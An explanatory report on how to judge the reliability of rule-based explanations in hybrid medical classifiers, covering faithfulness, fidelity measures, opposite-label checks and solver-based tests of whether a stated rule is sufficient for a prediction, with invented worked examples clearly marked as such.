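# Evaluating the reliability of rule-based explanations in hybrid medical classifiers

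## How rules and statistical models are combined, and what a reliable explanation is

A hybrid medical classifier is a program that predicts a label for a patient, such as "heart disease present" or "heart disease absent", and gives a reason for it. The prediction comes at least partly from a statistical model, which has learned from past patients' records how measurements relate to diagnoses. Neural networks, support vector machines and random forests are common kinds. The reason comes from logical rules, which state that a label follows when certain conditions hold, for example "if creatinine is above 1.2, the patient has chronic kidney disease" (creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter badly).

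Designers combine rules with statistical models to give clinicians both an accurate label and a readable reason for it. Statistical models tend to predict well, but they use too many learned numbers for anyone to follow how they turn a patient's values into a label. A rule is easy to follow, but a set of rules on its own often predicts less well. Even when the label is correct, the reason given for it may be unreliable, and its reliability depends a good deal on how the designers combined the rules and the model.

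Neurosymbolic AI, the field that studies such combinations, has no agreed way of classifying them. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) describes a well-known scale of six types, from ordinary neural networks to a complete fusion of network and logic, which the scale's inventor says no system has reached. It also cites newer schemes that divide the field differently. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, who reviewed work from 2017 to mid-2025, use three groups: rules extracted from a network, knowledge injected into a network, and designs that are hybrid from the start. For judging an explanation, however, the relationship between the rule and the label matters most, and four arrangements are worth distinguishing on that basis.

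### Four ways to join the parts

Rules can take over when the statistical model is unsure. Most statistical models give a label and a confidence, which is the probability they assign to that label. Suppose a patient has a creatinine of 1.4, and the model's output is "no kidney disease" with a confidence of 0.55. The designers have set a confidence threshold of 0.6. Since 0.55 is below the threshold, the hybrid drops the model's label and applies the rules. The creatinine of 1.4 is above the rule's cut-off of 1.2, so the final label is "kidney disease". If the confidence had been 0.9, the hybrid would have kept the model's label without using the creatinine rule. *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (Wielinga and Heyninck, 2025) presents a system that works this way.

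Rules can also be derived after the prediction has been made. *Neurosymbolic AI in Medicine* (Jiménez-Ruiz, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called Doctor XAI, which explains the output of a neural network that predicts diagnoses from a patient's past visits. Suppose a woman's record lists diabetes and then high blood pressure, and the network predicts heart failure. Doctor XAI generates many artificial histories similar to hers, using a standard catalogue of diagnosis codes to decide which diagnoses count as similar. It runs the network on all of them and fits a decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no questions) to the network's predictions. The branch that matches her own history becomes the rule, perhaps "diabetes and high blood pressure, therefore heart failure". This rule describes how the network behaves on histories similar to hers, and the description may be good or poor.

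In a third arrangement, a network detects findings and rules draw the diagnosis from them. In a toy rule from Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues, an enlarged heart together with an obscured diaphragm indicates pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. If the network detects both findings in a chest X-ray, the rule produces that diagnosis. Miladinović, Biscontin and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic AI framework for explainable retinal disease classification from OCT images*, paired an image-reading network with a layer of expert-defined reasoning to distinguish six retinal diseases. In this arrangement the label does follow from the rule, but the rule operates on the list of findings rather than the image, so its diagnosis can be only as reliable as those findings.

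Finally, a score that comes from rules can be one input to the statistical model. *Bridging the Trust Gap* (Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy, 2026) does this for risk in pregnancy, using 1,014 patient records and 12 fuzzy rules based on obstetric guidelines. In a fuzzy rule, a condition can be partly true. The "prediabetic" range runs from 5 to 8.5 millimoles of blood sugar per litre and the "diabetic" range starts at 7.8, so a woman with a value of 8.0 counts partly as both. The rules give her a risk score between 0 and 100, which goes into XGBoost, a statistical model made of many small decision trees, alongside seven other values. XGBoost may still label a woman with a score of 70 low-risk if the other seven values suggest low risk. The rules' influence on the label may be modest, since the correlation between the fuzzy score and the patients' actual risk level was only 0.298, on a scale where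 1 means perfect agreement in ranking. The most important input was a measure of regional access to healthcare, which the researchers had generated synthetically from public data.

### Reading a rule with exceptions

The creatinine rule has a single condition. Most rules in Wielinga and Heyninck's system are longer because the algorithm that learns them, FOLD-R++, produces default rules, which hold unless an exception applies. In *FOLD-R++*, Wang and Gupta (2021) give the example of a rule that if something is a bird, it flies, unless it is a penguin. "Bird" is the default part and "not a penguin" is the exception part. Exceptions can have their own exceptions, and so on.

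One of the heart disease rules that Wielinga and Heyninck print looks like this in simplified notation:

```
heart disease is ABSENT if
    thal = 3
    and maximum heart rate > 71
    and not ab2, not ab3, ... not ab8

ab2 holds if
    chest pain = 4
    and major vessels is not 0
    and not ab1
```

The codebook needed to read the rule is in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988), the public dataset behind it. "Absent" means that an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries found less than 50 percent narrowing, so the heart is not necessarily healthy. "Thal = 3" means a normal result on a scan of blood flow in the heart muscle (6 and 7 stand for two kinds of defect). The heart rate is the highest that the patient reached, and nearly everyone who takes an exercise test will meet that condition because 71 beats a minute is an ordinary resting rate. The labels ab2 to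 ab8 name exceptions, and "ab" is short for "abnormal".

In the exception ab2, "chest pain = 4" is the codebook's value for asymptomatic, though it is easy to misread as the worst grade of pain. "Major vessels" is the number of large vessels, from 0 to 3, that show colour on fluoroscopy, a kind of moving X-ray. So ab2 applies to a patient without symptoms in whom fluoroscopy showed at least one vessel, unless ab1, an exception to ab2, applies. Wielinga and Heyninck print the definition of ab2 but not those of ab1 or ab3 to ab8, so a reader of the paper can follow the structure of this rule but cannot apply it to a patient.

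The word "not" in these rules stands for negation as failure, so "not ab2" counts as true whenever the program cannot prove ab2 from the facts it has. For a patient with a normal scan, a maximum heart rate of 150, chest pain coded 4 and one coloured vessel, the program can prove ab2 (if ab1 does not hold), which blocks the conclusion "absent". If the vessel count is deleted from the record, the program can no longer prove ab2. "Not ab2" then becomes true, and the patient is labelled "absent" if no other exception applies. The program treats the missing fact as false, even though nobody has found the vessels to be clear.

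FOLD-R++ learns rules for one of two classes and assigns any patient not covered by a rule to the other class. If the rules are for "absent", a label of "present" may simply mean that no rule covered the patient.

### What Wielinga and Heyninck did

Wielinga and Heyninck wanted to know whether rules of this kind could improve statistical models and make their predictions easier to interpret. They used five public datasets: heart disease (303 patients), autism screening in adults (704), breast cancer (569), chronic kidney disease (400) and Ecoli (336). They call all five medical, but the Ecoli task is to predict where in a cell a protein ends up and involves no patients.

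On each dataset they trained four statistical models: a random forest, a support vector machine, a small neural network, and k-nearest neighbours, which gives a patient the label most common among the most similar past patients. Separately, FOLD-R++ learned a rule base from the same training data. An answer set solver, a program that works out which conclusions follow from rules with exceptions, then applied the rules to the test patients. Because FOLD-R++ learned from the patients' true labels and not from the statistical models' outputs, the rule base is a second classifier that was not built to describe the statistical models.

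Wielinga and Heyninck set the confidence threshold at 0.6 for every dataset and model after preliminary trials. They also tried a threshold that adapted to the data, but dropped it because it overfitted the training data. They ran each of the 20 pairings of dataset and model ten times, each time splitting the data at random into 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing, with the same proportion of each label in both parts. Any two training sets share most of their patients, so the ten runs are weaker evidence than ten independent samples would be. They kept the learned rules only from pairings in which the hybrid's accuracy was significantly better, so the rules in the paper are selected from the successful pairings.

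The hybrids raised the accuracy of some models and lowered that of others. Wielinga and Heyninck conclude cautiously that the reliability of the explanations depends on the quality of the rules, the confidence threshold and how well the rules fit domain knowledge. They also write that the rules make predictions easier to understand and trust, but they base this claim on their own reading of the rules. No clinician took part in the study, and they leave evaluation with domain experts to future work.

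### Four questions about one explanation

"Reliable" can mean several things. Suppose a screen shows a clinician the label "chronic kidney disease" with the reason "creatinine above 1.2". One can ask whether the rule produced the label, whether the rule is true of patients, whether the facts it used are right, and whether it makes medical sense. The answer to any one of these questions can be no while the answers to the other three are yes.

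A rule can be medically sound even if it did not produce the label. Suppose a patient has the disease and a correctly measured creatinine of 1.6, and the hybrid displays a creatinine rule that any kidney specialist would accept. The statistical model's confidence was 0.95, so the hybrid kept the model's label, which was based mainly on the patient's haemoglobin. The displayed rule played no part in the prediction. A clinician who suspects a faulty creatinine test might therefore dismiss the warning, even though it did not depend on creatinine.

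A rule can also actually determine the label, use a correct value, and seem sensible, yet still be wrong about too many people. Creatinine tends to be higher in muscular people and can rise for a day or two with dehydration. In a clinic that often sees such patients, a cut-off of 1.2 will mark many healthy kidneys as diseased.

An explanation can also fail because the input data are wrong. If the laboratory mixed up two tubes and the 1.6 belongs to someone else, the explanation is worthless for this patient, even though the rule is accurate and medically reasonable and did determine the label.

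A different rule, "has an appointment at the dialysis clinic, therefore chronic kidney disease", fails only on medical sense. The rule is right nearly every time, the patient does have the appointment, and the label came from the rule. But it gives a doctor no medical reason for the diagnosis, because somebody had to diagnose the disease before booking the appointment.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the standard account of how faithful explanations differ from plausible ones, though they were writing about language software and not medicine. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a program with an added component, trained on explanations written by people, that writes an explanation for every decision.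 The text may read well, but nothing ties it to the decision. They suggest that the worst case may be a judge who must weigh a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A clinician shown an unfaithful rule is in much the same position.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise keeping human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. People who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Better performance by users doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine software that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users will do better because the nicer-looking highlights go with the correct answers, but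 the highlights reveal nothing about how the software works.

They hold models described as "inherently interpretable" to the same standard, because that claim still needs checking. They also doubt that an explanation can be strictly faithful, because it simplifies the model and so must differ from it somewhere, and they would rather measure degrees of faithfulness. That doubt seems to apply most strongly to rules generated after the prediction, as in Doctor XAI. When a rule overrides the statistical model, the rule itself produces the label, so citing the rule can be a strictly faithful explanation of that step, provided the program ran as its designers describe.

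### How developers build and test such systems now

Much of the newest work replaces the small statistical model with a large language model, a program such as GPT-4 that generates text. Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine*, searched four databases, screened 2,934 records and found 21 studies that joined a language model to rules or other structured knowledge, all of them from 2025 or 2026. They sort the systems by how much power the structured part has over the output:

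- In structured output, the language model turns text into facts for a symbolic program to process, which resembles the network that detects findings.
- In rule-guided generation, the rules go into the model's input, somewhat as the fuzzy score does in the pregnancy system.
- In knowledge retrieval, the system looks up structured medical knowledge and adds it to the input, and the model still writes the final answer.
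- In iterative validation, a symbolic checker can reject an answer and make the model try again. This is close to an override, except that a broken constraint sets it off and not low confidence.

The review included only systems whose symbolic part was active while the system produced its output, so the list excludes explanations added only afterwards.

The median improvement over each study's comparison system rose with the power of the structured part, from 9 percent for structured output to 16, 26 and finally 40 percent for iterative validation. These figures are weak evidence because only 14 studies gave comparisons, and they used different tasks, measures and baselines. The review is also inconsistent. In the text, all 21 studies are at high risk of bias and the largest improvement is 125.6 percent, but in the table, 15 of the studies are at low risk and the largest improvement is 226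 percent.

Gorenshtein and colleagues' counts of how developers test their systems are more useful. Nine of the 21 studies checked their system on independent data. All 21 had people evaluate the output, sometimes a panel of only three to five raters, and 12 described some kind of audit trail. Gorenshtein and colleagues did not collect any measure of whether an audit trail matched what had produced the answer, so their evidence concerns accuracy and plausibility far more than faithfulness. The failures they list mostly involve the facts and knowledge the systems used. Eight studies had outdated medical content, and seven had failures to connect ordinary words to the right concept (one system could not interpret "liver gunk"). Four studies reported that performance depended on where the developers set a threshold.

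A prototype for children with cerebral visual impairment, in which poor vision stems from the brain and not the eye, is the reverse case: here faithfulness is nearly guaranteed and almost everything else is open. Miladinović, Biscontin and colleagues (2026), in *A Symbolic Inference System for AI Decision Support in Multimodal Assessment*, encoded the records of 62 children as facts and applied rules that two clinicians on the team had written beforehand. The rules first require that disease of the eye or optic nerve does not explain the child's problem. After that, any of three abnormal findings supports the diagnosis, each with a weight that one of the clinicians assigned: 0.80 for eye movements, 0.75 for the visual field and 0.70 for the brain's electrical response to visual stimuli. A child with all three gets a support score of

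1 − (1 − 0.80) × (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.70) = 0.985.

Every score comes with the rules and findings that produced it. The system also treats missing data more carefully than the heart disease rule does, because it can enter a normal result as a separate fact and adds no fact for an unrecorded examination.

Miladinović and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their work. The score should not be read as a 98.5 percent chance of having the condition. At least one rule path held for 54 of the 62 children, but simply counting the children with an abnormal finding also gives 54. No single test defines the disease, and the team had no independent diagnosis for comparison, so they could not measure accuracy. The two clinicians who wrote the rules also reviewed the findings that the rules use, and they could see the rest of each child's clinical information when they did so. No outside expert validated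 the rules, and the team did not test how clinicians would use the output. They write that being able to trace a conclusion does not by itself establish that the encoded knowledge is clinically valid. The team has not yet built the neural half of the hybrid, which would extract findings directly from scans and eye-movement recordings.

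## Checking whether the rule shown produced the prediction

In a program made only of rules, such as the one for children with visual impairment, the rules produce every label, but in a hybrid the statistical model sets many of them. The screen may show a rule beside those labels too. An evaluator can use the system's logs to find out which part set a label, without medical knowledge or new patients. For each case, the logs should record the statistical model's label and confidence, the confidence threshold in force, the rule base's label, the rule that matched (if any) and the final label.

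### Sorting the cases

In a hybrid like Wielinga and Heyninck's, these entries place every case in one of three groups. A case is an override if the confidence was below the threshold, so that the rules set the label. Otherwise the statistical model set it, and the case is agreeing if the rules give the same label and conflicting if they give the other one. Here are 200 invented patients, each with a final label of "disease" or "no disease":

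| Group | Patients | Final label correct | Accuracy | What the screen can truthfully state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | 20 | 13 | 65% | The model was unsure, so this rule set the label |
| Agreeing | 150 | 141 | 94% | The model set the label, and a separate rule gives the same one |
| Conflicting | 30 | 21 | 70% | The model set the label, and the rules give the other one |
| All | 200 | 175 | 87.5% | |

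If the screen shows a rule beside every label, a clinician will probably assume that rules produced all 200 predictions, although they produced only 20. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) defines a hybrid's transparency as the share of cases that its interpretable part handles, so the transparency here is 10 percent.

The word "because" is accurate only for the overrides. Even there, the full reason the creatinine rule set the label is that creatinine was above 1.2 and the model's confidence was only 0.55. If the log shows that no rule held and FOLD-R++'s default label applied, the accurate reason is "no rule for 'disease absent' applied to this patient", which is much less informative than a rule about creatinine. An override also may not change the label. If the model's own label already matched the rules' label in 8 of the 20 overrides, the rules changed only 12 of the 200 labels.

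In the agreeing cases, the rule did not produce the label, because the model would have given the same label without the rule base. In the conflicting cases, the rule doesn't even support the label. Since there are only two possible labels, the rules are right in the 9 of these 30 conflicting cases where the model is wrong. If the screen doesn't show the conflict, the clinician misses a useful warning.

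It is easier to determine whether a rule produced the prediction in some other designs. When a network detects findings and rules infer the diagnosis from them, the rules produce every diagnosis. Doctor XAI derives its rules after the prediction, so they never produce it. When a fuzzy rule score is one of several inputs to the statistical model, the logs are not enough to tell, because they do not show how much the score contributed.

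### Three printed cases

Among the patients Wielinga and Heyninck describe, patient22 is a conflicting case from the breast cancer data. The statistical model correctly gave the label "malignant", while the rules supported "benign". If a screen had shown the rules' conclusion as the reason, a doctor would have seen an argument for a harmless lump next to a correct warning of cancer. Patient4 is an agreeing case, so the reason shown fits the label, but the rules did not set that label either. Wielinga and Heyninck acknowledge this limit in their conclusion. When the statistical model is confident, their system records a proof tree (the chain of facts and rules behind the rule base's conclusion) but does not use it.

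Patient5 and patient34 are more puzzling. The paper presents both as overrides, where the rules correct the statistical model, so the reason and the label should match by construction. But in each case the printed reason supports the opposite of the printed corrected label, so the rule shown cannot have produced that label.

The simplest explanation is that the write-up swapped the model's label and the corrected label, since both examples would make sense with the labels switched back. This is an inference, and Wielinga and Heyninck do not mention such a mistake. A worse possibility is that the program mixed up the codes for the two labels and so reversed the rules' conclusions. That seems less likely, because the paper prints rules only from pairings in which the hybrid was significantly more accurate than the model alone, and a program that reversed every override would probably have lowered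 the accuracy. The raw log entries for the two patients would show which error, if either, occurred. Until someone checks them, neither case can be used as evidence that the system's explanations are faithful, even though faithfulness should be easiest to show in cases like these.

### What fidelity measures

Many studies do not sort cases in this way and report a single number, fidelity:

fidelity = (cases in which the rules and the model give the same label) ÷ (all cases)

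For the 200 invented patients, the rules match the model's own label in the 150 agreeing cases and in 8 of the overrides, so fidelity is 158 ÷ 200, or 79 percent. The formula does not include the true diagnosis, so rules that match all of a model's labels, including its mistakes, have perfect fidelity.

A high figure can hide very poor agreement on a rare label. Suppose a model labels 100 of 1,000 patients "disease" and 900 "no disease":

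| Model's label | Patients | Rules give the same label | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disease | 900 | 880 | 98% |
| Disease | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

For 80 of the 100 patients with a disease label, the rules support the opposite conclusion, even though the overall figure is 90 percent. Doctors are most likely to read the explanations for these patients. A single rule that labels everybody healthy could also reach 90 percent.

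Reporting fidelity separately for each label exposes the problem. Another option is to treat the model's labels as correct and calculate the usual accuracy measures against them, as *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) does for rules in answer set programming. In the example, the model labels 100 patients "disease" and the rules label 40, but only 20 patients are in both groups. The F-score combines the two proportions, 20 of 100 and 20 of 40, and is low if either is low. Here it is 0.29. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) suggests measuring fidelity this way when the model predicts one label much more often than the other.

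Average fidelity can also hide differences between groups of patients. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, compared simple explanation models with the complex models they imitated on four datasets, including one on deaths in intensive care. Fidelity for disadvantaged groups was up to 21 percent lower than the average. Training the explanation models on balanced data narrowed the gaps but did not close them. In a simulation, larger fidelity gaps could also lead to larger differences between groups in the accuracy of people's decisions.

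Agreement between the rules and the model also depends on whether any rule covers the case. In *Forest-ORE*, Haddouchi and Berrado (2024) extracted small sets of rules from random forests and tested them on 36 datasets. On average, the rules gave the same label as the forest in 93 percent of cases. When no rule covered a case and a default label was used instead, agreement was only about 55 percent. These cases made up about 5 percent of the total, so they hardly affected the average.

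### The same label for different reasons

Rules can match all of a model's outputs without describing how the model works. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity (giving the same outputs as the model) from internal fidelity (reaching them in the same way). The formula above measures only external fidelity.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example from criminal justice. Models that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again mostly use age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the available data, so a rule about race could reproduce a model's predictions quite accurately even if the model had no information about race. A judge who read that rule as the model's reasoning would wrongly conclude that the model used race. Rudin suggests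 calling such rules "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

Chronic kidney disease tends to raise creatinine and lower haemoglobin, so a model that relies entirely on haemoglobin may give nearly the same labels as a rule about creatinine. An evaluator can test whether creatinine influenced a prediction by changing only that value in the patient's record and running the model again. If no change to creatinine, however large, alters the label or the confidence, it did not influence that prediction.

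Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, ran a similar test on eleven large language models, using 3,270 yes-or-no questions that each came with a passage of text. For each pair of models, they compared how strongly the two leaned towards "yes" or "no". Then they deleted one sentence at a time from the passage and compared how far each deletion shifted the two models' answers. They measured similarity with r², which is 1 if one model's values predict the other's perfectly and 0 if they do not help. The median r² was 0.72 for the answers but only 0.45 for the effects of the deletions, so models that gave similar answers often depended on different sentences.

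Part of the similarity in answers arose because both models tended to be right. For one pair, r² was 0.66 over all questions, but when Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by true answer, it was 0.42 for "yes" and 0.35 for "no". The gap between similarity in answers and similarity in reasons also narrowed once they took the true answer into account, and it reversed for questions that both models got right. Language models processing passages are also very different from a rule base applied to laboratory values. Still, the experiment shows that similarity in outputs and similarity in reasons are separate things to measure, and that the first can be much higher than the second.

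### A network compiled into rules

One way to avoid the problem is to replace the original network with the extracted rules when making predictions. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie presented such a method in *From MLPs to Logic* at a workshop in July 2026. They trained a neural network, fitted a decision tree to its predictions and turned the branches of the tree into rules. They then removed the less useful rules and compiled the rest into a new network whose layers calculate only those rules. Each condition scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. The new network multiplies the scores within a rule, so one failed condition makes the rule's score 0, and it combines the scores a and b of two rules for the same label as a + b − ab.

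They tried this on a breast cancer dataset and a diabetes survey. They define fidelity as the share of cases in which the decision tree and the original network give the same label, and they list it among the measures they report. But the paper gives no fidelity figure, only accuracies. These still set limits on how often the final rules can agree with the network:

| | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
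|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original network | 94% | 77% |
| Accuracy of all extracted rules | 89% (14 rules) | 72% (31 rules) |
| Accuracy of the final rules | 92% (4 rules) | 73% (8 rules) |
| Possible agreement between final rules and network | 86–98% | 50–96% |

The last row follows from the error rates. In the breast cancer data, the network misclassifies 6 percent of patients and the four rules misclassify 8 percent. They disagree on 14 percent of patients if their errors never overlap, but on only 2 percent if the rules repeat all the network's errors. In the diabetes data, errors are so common that, judging from the accuracies alone, the eight rules might match the network almost always or only half the time.

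Alsowail and colleagues chose which rules to keep partly by accuracy, which is another reason not to assume high fidelity. A rule that reproduces one of the network's mistakes lowers accuracy, so choosing rules this way can make them better at diagnosis but worse at describing the network.

How much this matters depends on which network the clinic uses. The compiled network can predict only through its rules, so every case is like an override, and a rule is a faithful reason for the label. If the clinic keeps the original network for its higher accuracy and shows the rules next to its output, the rules only approximate that network, and how well they do so is unknown.

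An evaluator can also test a rule's influence in a compiled network by removing the rule. When Alsowail and colleagues removed one rule for "benign", accuracy fell from 89 percent to 36 percent, so that rule determined many labels. Removing any one of eight other rules made almost no difference. Those eight may still have contributed to some predictions, since two rules can hold for the same patient and either one would be enough for the label.

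### Would the opposite label also have had a reason?

Some displays take the label first and then look for a rule that fits it. If the rule base contains rules for both labels, such a display may be able to justify either one. Take two invented rules:

```
kidney disease      if creatinine > 1.2
no kidney disease   if no albumin in urine
```

Albumin is a blood protein that damaged kidneys often leak into the urine. Suppose that everyone in the training data with creatinine above 1.2 had kidney disease and everyone without albumin in the urine was healthy, so nobody had both high creatinine and albumin-free urine. A rule that predicts disease from high creatinine and a rule that predicts no disease from the absence of albumin would then both fit the training data perfectly. For a new patient with a creatinine of 1.4 and no albumin in the urine, the screen shows the creatinine rule if the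 statistical model labels her "kidney disease" and the albumin rule if it labels her "no kidney disease". She would get a sensible-looking reason either way, so we cannot tell from the reason why the model produced one label rather than the other.

To run the opposite-label check, an evaluator gives the explanation component the label that the model did not choose for each logged case and counts how often it still returns a rule. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists a related measure, the number of cases that more than one rule covers. It notes that evaluators can count overlaps between rules for different labels separately from those between rules for the same label. Only the first kind is a problem here, because two rules for the same label merely repeat each other.

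Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) formalise this requirement as Coherence in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*. If two cases have different labels, the reasons for those labels must contradict each other, so that no case can satisfy both. They prove that a method working from a sample of cases can't always guarantee Coherence if it must also give every case a reason that is part of that case's data and contains no unnecessary conditions. The kidney rules violate Coherence because the sample contained no patient with both features, so one condition seemed enough for each label. Amgoud and colleagues construct methods that guarantee both Coherence and a reason for every case, but some of those reasons include conditions that are unnecessary for the sample.

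Such overlaps can arise in real rule bases. In the breast cancer rules of Alsowail and colleagues, one rule concludes "malignant" from a single condition on the texture of the cell nuclei, and another concludes "benign" from a single condition on their fractal dimension, a measure of how irregular their outline is. A tumour could meet both conditions because they concern different measurements. Both labels would then score 1, so the scores alone would not determine the prediction. If the program breaks such ties in a fixed order, that order is part of the reason for the prediction, and the explanation should mention it. Removing the "benign" rule and two others raised the accuracy from 89 to 92 percent, which is consistent with some of the rules conflicting.

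Rudin describes the same weakness in heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that a network used. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Rudin complains that researchers often show only the map for the correct label, which makes the method look more informative than it is.

FOLD-R++ produces rules for only one of the two labels, so a rule for "absent" has no competing rule for "present". But a rule can pass the opposite-label check without having caused the prediction. For patient22, the model assigned one label while the rules supported the other.

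### An agreeing rule as a second opinion

If a statistical model and a separate rule base both arrive at "kidney disease", the label seems more trustworthy, whichever of them set it. Doctors similarly value a second opinion even though it had no influence on the first. A designer might therefore argue that it is too strict to require that the rule shown produced the prediction.

The invented patients give this argument some support. The model was right in 90 percent of the 180 cases where it set the label. Its accuracy was only slightly higher, at 94 percent, when the rules agreed with it, but fell to 70 percent when they disagreed, so disagreement is a much stronger signal than agreement.

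Real results show a similar pattern. In the tests by Haddouchi and Berrado, the extracted rules gave the forest's label in 95 percent of the cases that the forest got right and in 74 percent of those it got wrong. If these averages are treated as a single pool of cases, the forest was right about 91 percent of the time overall, 93 percent when the rules agreed with it and 66 percent when they disagreed. The pooled figures are rough because the 36 datasets differ a good deal. The rules reproduced most of the forest's mistakes, which is not surprising, since they were extracted from it.

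The rules in Wielinga and Heyninck's system should provide a better second opinion, because they do not come from the model's output. But the rules and the model were learned from the same patients' records, so an error in those records, such as a batch of wrong diagnoses, could cause the same mistakes in both.

The defence therefore works only if the rules can produce a different diagnosis from the model's, which excludes any display that searches for a rule to fit the model's label. The screen must also show conflicts as readily as agreement, because conflicts provide most of the information. The wording must not present a corroborating rule as the cause of the prediction. If the screen states that the model predicted kidney disease and that a separate creatinine rule gave the same result, a doctor who learns that the creatinine sample was contaminated can discount the rule's result but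 still has good reason to follow up the model's prediction.

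## Checking whether the stated conditions are enough for the prediction

Even if creatinine influenced a prediction, other values may have mattered too. A screen that gives "creatinine above 1.2" as the whole reason for "kidney disease" implies that the model would have chosen this label whatever the patient's other results were. An evaluator can test this by keeping creatinine above 1.2, varying everything else, and looking for a combination of values that gets a different label. A rule can pass this test even if the model's label is medically wrong.

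### What counts as sufficient

Suppose a model κ gives a patient with values v the label c, and S is the set of features in the stated reason. S is a sufficient explanation if the following holds:

for every possible patient x, if x has the same values as v on all features in S, then κ(x) = c.

*Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) also writes this requirement as a probability. Given the values in S, the probability that the classifier predicts the same label must be exactly 1.

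A list of all the patient's values is always sufficient for the prediction, but it is useless as an explanation. Researchers therefore look for a minimal sufficient explanation, also called an abductive explanation, which becomes insufficient if any feature is removed. Testing the removal of each feature on its own is enough, because fixing more values never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so a set that is already insufficient cannot become sufficient by losing more features.

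The definition fixes exact values, but most rules state ranges. To test "creatinine above 1.2" as written, the evaluator must also vary creatinine across the values above 1.2. This test is harder to pass, because a creatinine of 3.0 might be enough to determine the label when 1.3 is not.

### Searching for a counterexample

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use a three-feature model that is small enough to check by hand. With medical names for its features, it labels a patient "kidney disease" if at least two of three findings are present: high creatinine, albumin in the urine and low haemoglobin. Our patient has the first two, and the screen gives "high creatinine" as the reason. With creatinine fixed, four combinations are possible:

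| Creatinine | Albumin in urine | Haemoglobin | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Normal | Disease (our patient) |
| High | Yes | Low | Disease |
| High | No | Low | Disease |
| High | No | Normal | No disease |

The last row is a counterexample, so high creatinine alone is not sufficient. To find a reason that is, start with all three values fixed and try to free them one at a time:

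1. Free haemoglobin. The patient still has two findings, so the label cannot change, and haemoglobin can stay out of the reason.
2. Free albumin as well. A patient with only high creatinine gets "no disease", so albumin must go back in.
3. Free creatinine instead. A patient with only albumin gets "no disease", so creatinine must go back in too.

The minimal sufficient explanation is "high creatinine and albumin in the urine". A patient with all three findings would have three such explanations, one for each pair, and which one the procedure returns would depend on the order in which it frees the values.

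Real models allow too many combinations to list in a table, so researchers use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and numerical constraints. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) did this for XGBoost. They turned each test in its trees into a yes-or-no variable and each path into a statement such as "if these tests hold, this tree adds 0.3 to the score for disease". Further constraints add up the scores for each label and select the label with the highest total.

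To check a rule, Ignatiev and colleagues add its conditions to the constraints, along with the requirement that the classifier predicts a different label. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, those values are a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the rule is sufficient. Repairing a faulty rule takes one such search per feature, as in the three steps above. They first try to free the features that the rule does not mention, so that the repaired rule keeps as much of the original as possible.

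### Rules that fired but are not enough

When rules set the label themselves, one might expect the conditions of the rule that fired to be sufficient. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, gives a counterexample using a decision list, in which the first rule whose conditions hold sets the label. Its first four rules are:

```
1. if x1 and x3              then label 1
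2. else if x2 and x4 and x6  then label 0
3. else if not x1 and x3     then label 1
4. else if x4 and x6         then label 0
```

When x2, x4 and x6 are true and everything else is false, rule 2 fires. Its three conditions are not sufficient for the prediction, because rule 1 would have fired first if x1 and x3 had also been true. Adding "not x3" fixes this. It also makes x2 unnecessary, because rule 4 would give label 0 anyway. The minimal explanation is therefore "not x3, x4 and x6".

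The default rules in Wielinga and Heyninck's system have a similar weakness if a screen leaves out their exceptions, because any exception could block the label.

An override also depends on the statistical model's confidence being low, and a different haemoglobin value might raise that confidence. High creatinine is therefore enough to determine the rule base's label but not the hybrid's final label. To test the final label, an evaluator would have to encode the statistical model, the confidence threshold and the rule base together.

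### How often sampled rules fail

Many explanation tools don't search systematically for counterexamples. Anchors, a widely used method from 2018, looks for a short rule by sampling. It repeatedly varies the values not in the rule and keeps conditions under which the model's label almost always stays the same.

Ignatiev and colleagues used their solver to check Anchors rules for XGBoost models on five datasets, none of them medical. In the table, "incorrect" means a counterexample exists, and "redundant" means the rule is sufficient but has an unnecessary condition.

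| Dataset | Cases | Incorrect | Redundant | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of US adults | 5,579 | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| Online loans | 4,414 | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Reoffending after prison | 3,696 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 778 | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

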